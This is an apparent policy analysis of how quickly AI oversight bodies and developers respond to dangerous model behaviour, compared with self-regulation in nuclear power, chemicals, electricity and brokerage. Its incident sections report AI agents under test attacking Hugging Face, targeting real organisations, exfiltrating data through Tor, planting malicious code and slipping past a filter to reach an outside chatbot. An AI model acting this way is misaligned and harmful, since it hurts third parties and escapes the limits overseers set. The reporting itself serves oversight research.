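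Hugging Face knew about the attack, while OpenAI had the records that could show who was behind it. A body that received reports from victims and could search developers' records might have connected the two within a day or so, even without understanding the model better than OpenAI did.

METR's *Featured Research* dates the organization's investigation to August 26, about six weeks after the attack. The investigation helped explain how the agents had behaved, but the incident was already widely known by then.

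The public heard about the Medicare case after about three months, and about Anthropic's earliest breach after three to four months. Neither gap shows when the company's leaders found out. Google and Meta have also reported since July that models in testing took unexpected or forbidden actions, according to Dima.

The British institute was in a better position in its own tests because it was running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models itself. It had a record of what the models did in its own logs, so it could find out before either company's leaders, without waiting for a developer to tell it. But it could run those tests only because it already had the models.

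### Why leaders will usually stay ahead

A company's leaders can ask for any result on the day it appears, while an outside evaluator, even one the company welcomes, needs permission to see it. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed roughly 15 employees and wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic still refused, in a few cases, to provide information it considered too sensitive.

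Outsiders also need insiders to explain the evidence to them. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believed, knew more than anyone else about measuring the company's acceleration. The two met often with METR's team, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. If METR was right about them, they must have understood much of the evidence before METR did, and they could have told their managers at any time.

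A company's leaders also know the context. Ord's objection depends on how much of Mythos's improvement came from a larger training run. Outsiders have to estimate that share, but Anthropic's leaders approved the run, and they know what they expected it to achieve and when the next one will start.

Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down suggests that he was already worried about the pace of progress before METR reported. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that he made the call on September 12, while METR was still working at the company and almost two months before it published. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for applying Anthropic's scaling policy, later said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Neither seems to have learned from METR that an important change was happening, although METR may have given them a better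 estimate of its size.

### Why leaders may know and still discount it

A company's leaders can have all the relevant numbers and still decide that they don't matter much. This is easy when change is gradual, because if each model is only slightly better than expected, there is no particular day when someone has to call an emergency meeting. For example, Anthropic's factor of 1.97 was below 2, so the company could reasonably say that it hadn't reached its threshold. But METR's range of uncertainty was far wider than the 0.03 gap, and someone with no stake in the answer might have concluded that the company should already behave as if it had crossed the threshold.

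Leaders also have a financial reason to wait. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that earns most of its money from new models loses revenue almost immediately when it delays one. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt similar ones.

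The ability to do AI research is a dangerous capability for AI to have, but it is also part of the business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve its own successors. If he is right, a graph showing progress on this capability can please investors for the same reason it worries the safety team. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race toward greater autonomy even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

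But commercial pressure didn't stop Anthropic from announcing that it had met its threshold. The announcement came nine days before its shares were due to begin trading, according to the schedule Playtech.ro reports. Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to be candid, and some investors may have taken the announcement as good news. A private company with no prospectus to file would be more worrying if it reached a similar threshold, because its leaders could discuss the evidence for months without having to tell anyone.

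An independent evaluator doesn't lose revenue when a model is late, so it should find it easier to acknowledge a gradual change. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although it still depends on companies for access.

Customers may notice some changes before either leaders or evaluators do. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. According to CBS News, new models could also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Each developer hears mainly from its own customers, so a body that collected reports from every developer's customers could recognize a pattern that each company's leaders had seen as a few isolated complaints.

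## How quickly have these bodies acted?

On the morning of July 28, 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour they had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines. The institute published its *Incident Report* a week later. None of the other outside bodies in this table acted as fast, but the institute was dealing with its own machines and could switch them off.

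| What became known, and when | Who acted | What they did | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were targeting real people during British tests (July 28) | AI Security Institute | Published a finding (August 4) | 7 |
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (July 21) | METR | Published a finding (August 26) | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra was on the market (September 3) | AI Security Institute | Published a finding (September 28) | 25 |
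| Trump had ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new models (June 2) | White House | Finished a testing framework (by August 4) | Up to 63 |
| Hassabis had proposed a standards body (July 14) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Plan to launch one (about January 1, 2027) | 171, if on time |
| Six companies had signed the White House Accord (September 29) | White House task force and the companies | Agreed on deadlines (December 3) | 65 |
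| The same | The companies | Are due to meet the first deadlines (December 31) | 93 |
| The EU AI Office could now demand information (August 2) | EU AI Office | Sent its first requests (August 24 or 29) | 22 or 27 |

Strictly speaking, a response lag ends when a decision affects a model, and no public account shows that any action in the table has done so yet. METR and the British institute published findings. The White House and the companies wrote standards or planned to. The EU AI Office asked questions, which may eventually lead to an order.

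The starting dates aren't equivalent either. The institute's count starts on July 28, when it learned of dangerous behavior, while the Accord's starts on September 29, when six executives signed a document about dangers that had been in the news for months. The Accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, but 163 days after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The EU AI Office made its first requests 34 or 39 days after that disclosure.

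### Findings take days or weeks

The British institute spent part of its week notifying GitHub that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public project there, and working with the company to remove what the agent had left behind.

The developers responded mostly with statements. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership and called for a broader conversation about safe evaluation. OpenAI published its own post and also disclosed there that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website during a test conducted by the security company Irregular. Publishing a finding can therefore lead developers to disclose more, even if nobody changes a model.

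The institute published its own embarrassing incident much faster than some companies did. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed on September 18 that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google may not have known about the hacks for all of the roughly four months in between, but its disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal rather than by an oversight body.

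The institute was slower to change its own methods. It had allowed agents open internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time, so nobody noticed the agents' unauthorized actions until three days after they began.

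After the incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. On October 1, 65 days after the alert, the institute announced that it could resume most of its work. In the meantime, its best tool for detecting new hacking abilities was partly out of use.

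### Standards take months

The White House's testing framework was the fastest of the standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on August 4 that it was complete. Trump's June order had given agencies 60 days to set the threshold for covered models, so they finished roughly on time. The presidential deadline and the narrow focus on hacking probably helped.

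The Accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. Trump announced a task force on October 4, and it had adopted its charter by October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force took another seven weeks to agree on dates with the six companies. Crowell & Moring say it also has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due around February 1, 2027.

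A government can respond faster when it only has to make a statement. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes speculation in late November that models at the leading labs had made mathematical breakthroughs that could undermine some encryption. CNA reports that by December 3 the White House was repeating an assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The statement may have been useful reassurance, but it didn't give companies a rule to follow.

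The planned Standards Authority has the longest lag in the table, at 171 days. According to Stan, the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so the lag is counted to January 1, 2027, as a reasonable midpoint. The companies spent some of that time waiting for federal oversight that never came. Even if the body opens on time, it will still have to write its first standards.

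### What the companies did themselves

Developers made several decisions in the same period that did affect their models. On November 30, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their voluntary pauses when they renewed their calls for tighter rules (Grande, 2026).

| Decision | What prompted it | Days | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses some cyber evaluations (disclosed July 30) | Its own review of more than 141,000 test runs | Unknown | None reported |
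| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced August 18) | The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its agents on July 20 | Up to 29 | Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed the attack |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its strongest models (by September 25) | By one account, an agent that got around internet restrictions on September 20 | Up to 5 | None reported |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | Its own researchers' concerns | Unknown | None reported |
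| Anthropic delays training its next model (announced November 30) | No incident, according to Amodei | 20 after it announced that it had met its research threshold | METR had measured the speedup |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28, two days after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's work may have informed the decision to restart, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

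Accounts of the September pause disagree about the cause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, within five days, announced a much wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If that is right, OpenAI may have taken weeks or months to respond, depending on when it learned of the incidents.

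OpenAI said it had to balance GPT-6.1 Astra's capability against unauthorized behavior. The British institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra's forbidden attacks on the day the decision became public. OpenAI would normally have seen those results earlier, so they could have added to its researchers' concerns, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Anthropic's first pause also followed its own review. The Indian Express reports that, while it added safeguards, the company paused the evaluations in which its models had broken into three organizations. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic's review. In an August 31 post, Anthropic added that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

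Anthropic most recently decided to postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. Amodei said the delay was a proactive step toward a higher standard of safety, not a response to any incident, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration 25 days before the announcement, and Anthropic had known much of the underlying evidence for longer. METR's work could have strengthened the case for delay inside the company, but outsiders can't tell how much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi urges caution about stated motives in general, because he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances that aren't obvious.

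These pauses were also narrower than the headlines suggested. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier the same month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

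Still, the companies did change their practices. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It is also testing a 14-day wait between training each new model and letting its researchers use that model to develop the next one's capabilities. It gave METR employee-level access within 33 days of Amodei's promise to bring in embedded evaluators. Anthropic could make these changes quickly mainly because nobody outside the company had to agree to them.

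### How much capability grows during a delay

The same number of days matters more when models are improving faster. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every $T$ days, then over a delay of $d$ days it grows by a factor of

$$2^{d/T}.$$

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports Anthropic's view that task length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months as measured in March 2025. Here is what some of the delays amount to at each rate:

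| Delay | Days | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute's incident report | 7 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| A 30-day review | 30 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Accord signed to deadlines agreed | 65 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Accord signed to first deadlines | 93 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Hassabis's proposal to planned launch | 171 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

At the faster rate, if the best models could complete 10-hour tasks when Hassabis published his proposal, they would be able to complete 26-hour tasks when the new body opened. At the slower rate, they would reach about 17 hours. Capabilities would change little by comparison during a 30-day review. The model under review stays the same, but the tasks that the developers' newest models can complete may get about a fifth longer.

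The result is sensitive to the doubling time. The Executive Brief also gives Anthropic's figures of four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. At that rate, the factor for 171 days would be about 3.6.

The formula assumes that developers maintain the same pace, so it overstates growth if they all slow down. If only one pauses, the others still advance. During Anthropic's six-week delay, rivals that stayed on a four-month doubling trend would increase their task length by a factor of about 1.3. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the race is so close.

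Task length is also a poor measure of danger. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. If task length doubles every four months, it would less than double between those dates. But Sol failed the British institute's Zero Energy test every time, while Astra broke into the simulated company in every run it completed. For a defender, that difference is much greater than a factor of two. Models could also get much better at long but harmless tasks without becoming more dangerous.

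There is also no reliable way to check whether the trend is continuing, because METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours. The British institute has a similar problem, because models solved the Zero Energy test the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### Would a body act faster once it was running?

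It may be unfair to judge the Standards Authority by how long it takes to set up, because new organizations need staff, money and rules. One that took 171 days to launch might still review a model within a week.

Existing bodies have sometimes acted quickly. The British institute published its incident report in seven days. METR finished its research at Anthropic on October 29 and published its conclusions on November 5. Once an evaluator has staff, access and a working test, it can report a finding about as quickly as a company makes a decision.

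But the same bodies are much slower when they have to build something new. The institute took five months to build Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post, although Help Net Security gives 15.4 hours as the median. At a four-month doubling time, five months corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.4.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute has since built a series of harder simulations. A new body would have to learn to do this kind of repeated work before it could act as quickly as the institute.

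Existing bodies are also slow when they need several companies to agree. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement about 20 months after the Forum's launch and spent the last year of that time working out the terms.

The Standards Authority plans to produce mostly guidelines and definitions, so its work looks more like the Forum's than the British institute's. The time its founders have spent negotiating is a fair indication of how fast it would do that kind of work. It could become faster if it set up a testing team with standing access and let that team publish without asking the members first.

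Founding time also matters because a body can't review anything until it exists, however fast it eventually becomes. Between Hassabis's proposal and the end of November, before the new body existed, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

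## What does self-regulation in other industries show?

American nuclear utilities had a joint safety body by December 1979, about nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. By that standard, the 171 days that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need are not unusually long. Chemical companies took almost five years to respond to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Four older bodies have existed long enough to be judged by what they did after opening.

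| Body | Design | Information | Sanctions | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Private body that the utilities fund | Inspections by people who run other plants | Grades, peer pressure, insurance, and a regulator that can close a plant | A visit about every 17 months | Much safer operation, according to the main study |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | A trade association's code, compulsory for its members | Companies' reports on themselves; outside certification from 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | Yearly self-assessments | More pollution than at comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
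| North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) | Voluntary at first, later under a federal agency | Operating data from utilities; later also audits | None at first, later fines | Nearly four years from the 2003 blackout to mandatory rules | Voluntary rules didn't prevent the blackout |
| FINRA and its predecessor (brokers) | Compulsory membership, under the SEC | Examinations, complaints and tips | Fines and expulsion | More than four years from an insider's letter to a fraud investigation | Missed the Madoff and Stanford frauds |

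### Nuclear power

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to write and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, INPO expected more of a plant than the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did. INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and could not tell them how to meet its objectives.

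INPO's inspectors knew the work because utilities lent it employees and sent their own staff to evaluate other companies' plants. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, tough language and insurance rates. INPO kept its evaluations from the public but sent them to an insurer that the utilities sponsored. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

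INPO also reports its findings to each company's chief executive. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe briefings for these executives and an annual conference that all of them attend. A chief executive could therefore learn from INPO about a problem that the company's own managers had played down.

The NRC could step in if peer pressure failed. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* quotes the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at the plants, although they were not supposed to copy them or base regulatory action on them. The paper also recounts that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

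In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after 1979. The book is the most detailed study of the case, but it has no comparison group because no similar American plants were outside INPO. The NRC was also changing its own inspections in those years, so INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine.

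Confidentiality makes INPO's record harder to check. Public Citizen, a consumer group, obtained 56 INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas examined. INPO's officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make utilities defensive and less candid. Both could be right, since inspectors may learn more when they promise secrecy, but a regulator can also ignore secret findings more easily.

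A strong private body can also lead the government to do less. The NRC raised its special management inspections to 10 in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar but more thorough reviews. GAO found no evidence that, by 1991, the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, but the earlier cut shows how such reliance could begin.

### Chemicals

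Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied self-regulation programs, observes that trade associations impose environmental codes when the public thinks an industry is unsafe or lacks self-control. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made its code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

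The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time King and Lenox studied it.

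King and Lenox's 2000 study covers 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox used emissions data that federal law required plants to report, and gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then compared how much members and non-members improved relative to that prediction.

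Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the program began. From 1990 on, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. Companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members, which fits the suspicion that some joined to deflect scrutiny.

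The study gives stronger evidence that the program failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. Members' disadvantage relative to their sector was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Even so, a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), also found that members did worse. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program.

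The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller benefit, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas slightly higher emissions do it little harm.

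The obvious remedy was outside audits. The industry told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that it had already replaced the old codes and required outside verification of security (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, it required third-party certification for the whole program.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. These studies don't rule out a small benefit, but an auditor can certify that a company has a good management system without making its plants any cleaner. This is a warning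 for the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors to check whether a company's own controls work.

### Electricity

Power companies founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States and Canada. It wrote rules for keeping the grid stable, but it couldn't fine a utility for ignoring them.

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, and its control room staff didn't realize this for more than an hour. Operators at neighboring companies called to report signs of trouble on the lines, but the staff had no alarms to confirm the reports. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

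The neighbors' calls are a rare documented case of outsiders noticing a problem before the company's own operators did. The neighbors could see it because the companies share a physical grid, so a fault on one company's line shows up on another's instruments. AI developers have no such connection, so Google has no instrument that would detect a new ability in an unreleased Anthropic model.

A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's voluntary rules, and it recommended making the rules mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put NERC in charge of the new standards in 2006, and they became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Blackouts on this scale are too rare for a few years without one to prove that the fines work. But the industry had operated under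 voluntary rules for 35 years, and Congress replaced them only after a disaster.

Brokers also moved slowly from voluntary to compulsory membership. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) notes that Congress didn't generally require them to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. The author, an executive at a lobbying firm, takes this as a reason to let an AI body start voluntarily and learn what works. But the blackout is a reason to set a date in advance for making membership compulsory.

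### Brokers

FINRA had much stronger powers than the other three bodies started with. Between 2004 and 2008, it and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year and barred 433 people from the industry. It still missed two of the largest frauds in American history. A committee of its own public governors investigated why, and FINRA (2009) published the findings.

R. Allen Stanford's bank in Antigua sold supposedly safe certificates of deposit through a brokerage firm in Houston. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings about the certificates from at least five sources. In September 2003, an anonymous letter from a self-described insider called the business a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington had learned in training that certificates of deposit generally weren't securities, and he concluded that the matter was outside the organization's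 jurisdiction and passed the letter to the SEC.

His database entry mentioned the letter but didn't include a copy. The Dallas office, which examined Stanford's firm, didn't see the letter until May 2009, after the SEC had shut the scheme down.

In 2005 the lead examiner in Dallas also became suspicious, because the bank claimed to earn far more than its investments could plausibly produce. That July the SEC sent the office a five-page letter explaining why the returns were "too good to be true". The staff cut their investigation short, again because they doubted their jurisdiction, and the firm paid a $10,000 fine for its advertising. They didn't send the SEC's letter to senior management in Washington until December 2008.

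FINRA began to investigate the certificates as a fraud only in January 2008, 30 months after the SEC's letter and 52 months after the insider's. According to the SEC's letter, the firm's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004. By February 2009, investors had about $7.2 billion at stake, and they will never recover most of it.

The Stanford case was mainly a failure to respond. People at the organization knew enough to act, but that knowledge was spread across different offices, and the rules seemed to place the problem outside their remit. An AI oversight body could fail in the same way if its rules listed particular dangerous abilities and a tester reported one that wasn't on the list.

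FINRA failed to detect Bernard Madoff's fraud, which cost investors an estimated $64 billion. The committee found no evidence that anyone had complained to FINRA about it. Madoff kept his advisory business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts, told FINRA that he had no customer accounts, and omitted the business from his filings. FINRA's routine examinations relied mainly on what firms chose to disclose. Its examiners saw large, recurring payments to a related firm that brought Madoff investors, but didn't investigate them.

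The committee recommended a dedicated fraud unit, a better database and checks of firms' data against outside sources such as banks. FINRA's CEO promised to act on the findings (*Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*). According to Thomas, FINRA also created a whistleblower office in response to Madoff's fraud.

Critics still doubt that FINRA's penalties deter large firms. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than spend what it takes to comply.

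### What the stronger cases had in common

King, summarizing years of research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that effective programs have some way to discipline members (such as the threat of government regulation), impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. INPO fits this description well, while early Responsible Care had only the forum. FINRA had all three and still failed in the Stanford case, so these features are better seen as necessary than sufficient.

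INPO's members also expected to suffer together if one of them failed. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the utilities supported INPO because they recognized that any one company's actions affected all of them. American law strengthened this shared interest by making every reactor operator contribute if the damage from an accident exceeded the responsible plant's insurance. FINRA mostly lacked this shared interest, because a fraud at one brokerage firm does much less harm to the other 4,900 or so.

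A shared loss doesn't make companies behave well by itself, as Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains. Suppose that a safety measure costs a company $c$ and reduces the chance of a disaster by $q$, and that a disaster would cost each of the industry's $n$ members $L$. The company gains only $qL$ from the measure, while the industry as a whole gains $nqL$. If

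$$qL < c < nqL,$$

the company would rather skip the measure, although the industry would be better off if it didn't. With 27 members, which is INPO's number, a loss of 200 million dollars each and a one-point reduction in risk, the company gains 2 million dollars and the industry 54 million. A measure that costs 10 million is then worth imposing but not worth volunteering for. The shared loss gives the other members a reason to inspect and penalize the company. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but nobody inspected or penalized them.

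### Do these conditions hold in frontier AI?

If one AI developer's model caused a catastrophe, all developers would probably face strict laws. But they also compete for the same customers, so a smaller failure at OpenAI may bring business to Anthropic. Nuclear utilities had less to gain from each other's failures, because government regulation limited competition between them.

Rivalry also makes it hard to copy INPO's inspections. The equivalent would be engineers from Google spending weeks inside OpenAI, reading its test results and interviewing its staff, and then going back to work on Google's next model. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access without the conflict of interest, but its members haven't trained a frontier model at a rival company, so they may miss things that someone who had would notice.

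Insurance could make poor safety more expensive for developers, but its effect would be limited. Thomas observes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and that a developer has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it could pay. He thinks cybersecurity insurance has lately helped end the worst practices, such as failing to install updates. That would help with a developer's security but would provide little information about what its newest model can do.

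An AI body with perhaps a dozen members could watch each of them closely, and Thomas argues that nobody could hide as Madoff did among thousands of brokers. But having so few members also makes penalties harder to use. FINRA can expel 21 firms in a year and keep nearly all of its income, while an AI body that expelled one of its three largest members could lose much of its budget and its ability to monitor much of the frontier.

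INPO rarely needed the NRC's help, but every utility knew that INPO could ask for it and that the NRC could shut down a plant. The American AI industry has no regulator with comparable power. The EU's AI Office comes closer, because it can restrict a model's access to the European market.

Self-regulation also needs a public measure of success. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care wasn't working because the law required every large plant, member or not, to report its emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of them today. If an AI standards body achieved nothing, outsiders would have no comparable data from members and non-members to show it.

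Membership is another weak point of the planned American AI body, which would not include Chinese developers. By contrast, every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and nobody can run a plant in secret. The best open-weight models are also only months behind the leaders. INPO could press a utility to fix a plant, but no oversight body can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

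### Known faults and new abilities

Like FINRA's examiners, INPO's inspectors mostly looked for departures from known good practice. They knew how a well-maintained valve works, but people who test AI models have no such reference for an ability that no model has had before.

Inspectors who look only at management can miss problems even in familiar machinery. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) team examined the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984 and didn't foresee the chain of equipment failures that later disabled part of its cooling system. The NRC then replaced these inspections with detailed examinations of a single safety system, from its design to its installation and testing. Audits that cover only an AI developer's procedures have the same weakness as the earlier inspections.

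INPO's inspection timetable is also too slow for AI. A reactor changes little in the 17 months between visits, but if the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 19-fold in that time.

The closest parallel to warning about a new AI ability is a network that spreads news of unfamiliar dangers, such as the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which banks have had since 1999. A bank that suffers a new kind of attack can report it, anonymously if it prefers, so that others can block the same attack. Records with dates that show how much time these warnings save are hard to find. The task is also easier for banks than it would be for AI developers, because a bank that learns of a hostile internet address can search its own records for it within minutes, while a developer that hears about a rival's new model has to run tests.

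INPO has a similar network for accidents and near misses. In June 1989, for example, a maintenance error at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina cut the power to two pumps, and the operator had to shut down the reactor. INPO sent a report to the other utilities on September 27, about three to four months later. The NRC's staff didn't identify a need for their own warning until December, and they dropped their draft when they discovered that INPO had already sent one.

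This happened about 12 times in two years, during which the NRC issued roughly 180 notices of its own. The count includes only cases in which the NRC gave up its notice, so it doesn't show which body was usually faster. But these cases show that an industry body can sometimes warn other companies months before a regulator does. The Brunswick operator knew about the event before INPO did.

INPO's reports were confidential, so when the NRC did not publish its own notice, the public saw neither warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway. A delay of three to four months was acceptable for a maintenance problem that would change little from one plant to the next in that time. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of between 1.7 and 2 before the warning arrived.

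## What powers would a body need to act on a warning?

INPO could warn every nuclear utility about a fault, but only the NRC could order a plant to close. An AI oversight body could likewise learn of a dangerous ability early but have no way to make the developer act on it. Here are the powers such a body might have, from weakest to strongest, with a reasonable trigger for each.

| Power | Who holds it in early December 2026 | Evidence that should trigger it |
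|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | Testing institutes; evaluators whose contracts allow it | A result that testers have repeated or checked by hand |
| Demand information | EU AI Office; the US Federal Trade Commission, in consumer protection cases | An incident, a tip from staff or a score the company can't explain |
| Require a retest | EU AI Office, which can run its own evaluation | New tools or training since the last test, or two testers who disagree |
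| Delay a release | European Commission, for the European market; no American body under a law made for the purpose | A confirmed dangerous ability that the planned safeguards don't contain |
| Restrict internal use | No regulator | A model that escapes its test environment or gets past the company's monitors |
| Halt training | No regulator | Signs that the next model will be dangerous before safeguards for it exist |
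| Shut down a model in use | European Commission, for the European market; the US Commerce Department has done it once, through export controls | Harm under way, or strong evidence that it is close |

Ordinary law already provides some of the weaker powers. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. The FTC needed no AI statute, but it acted about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Florida is seeking one of the strongest powers without a regulator. According to Lau and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

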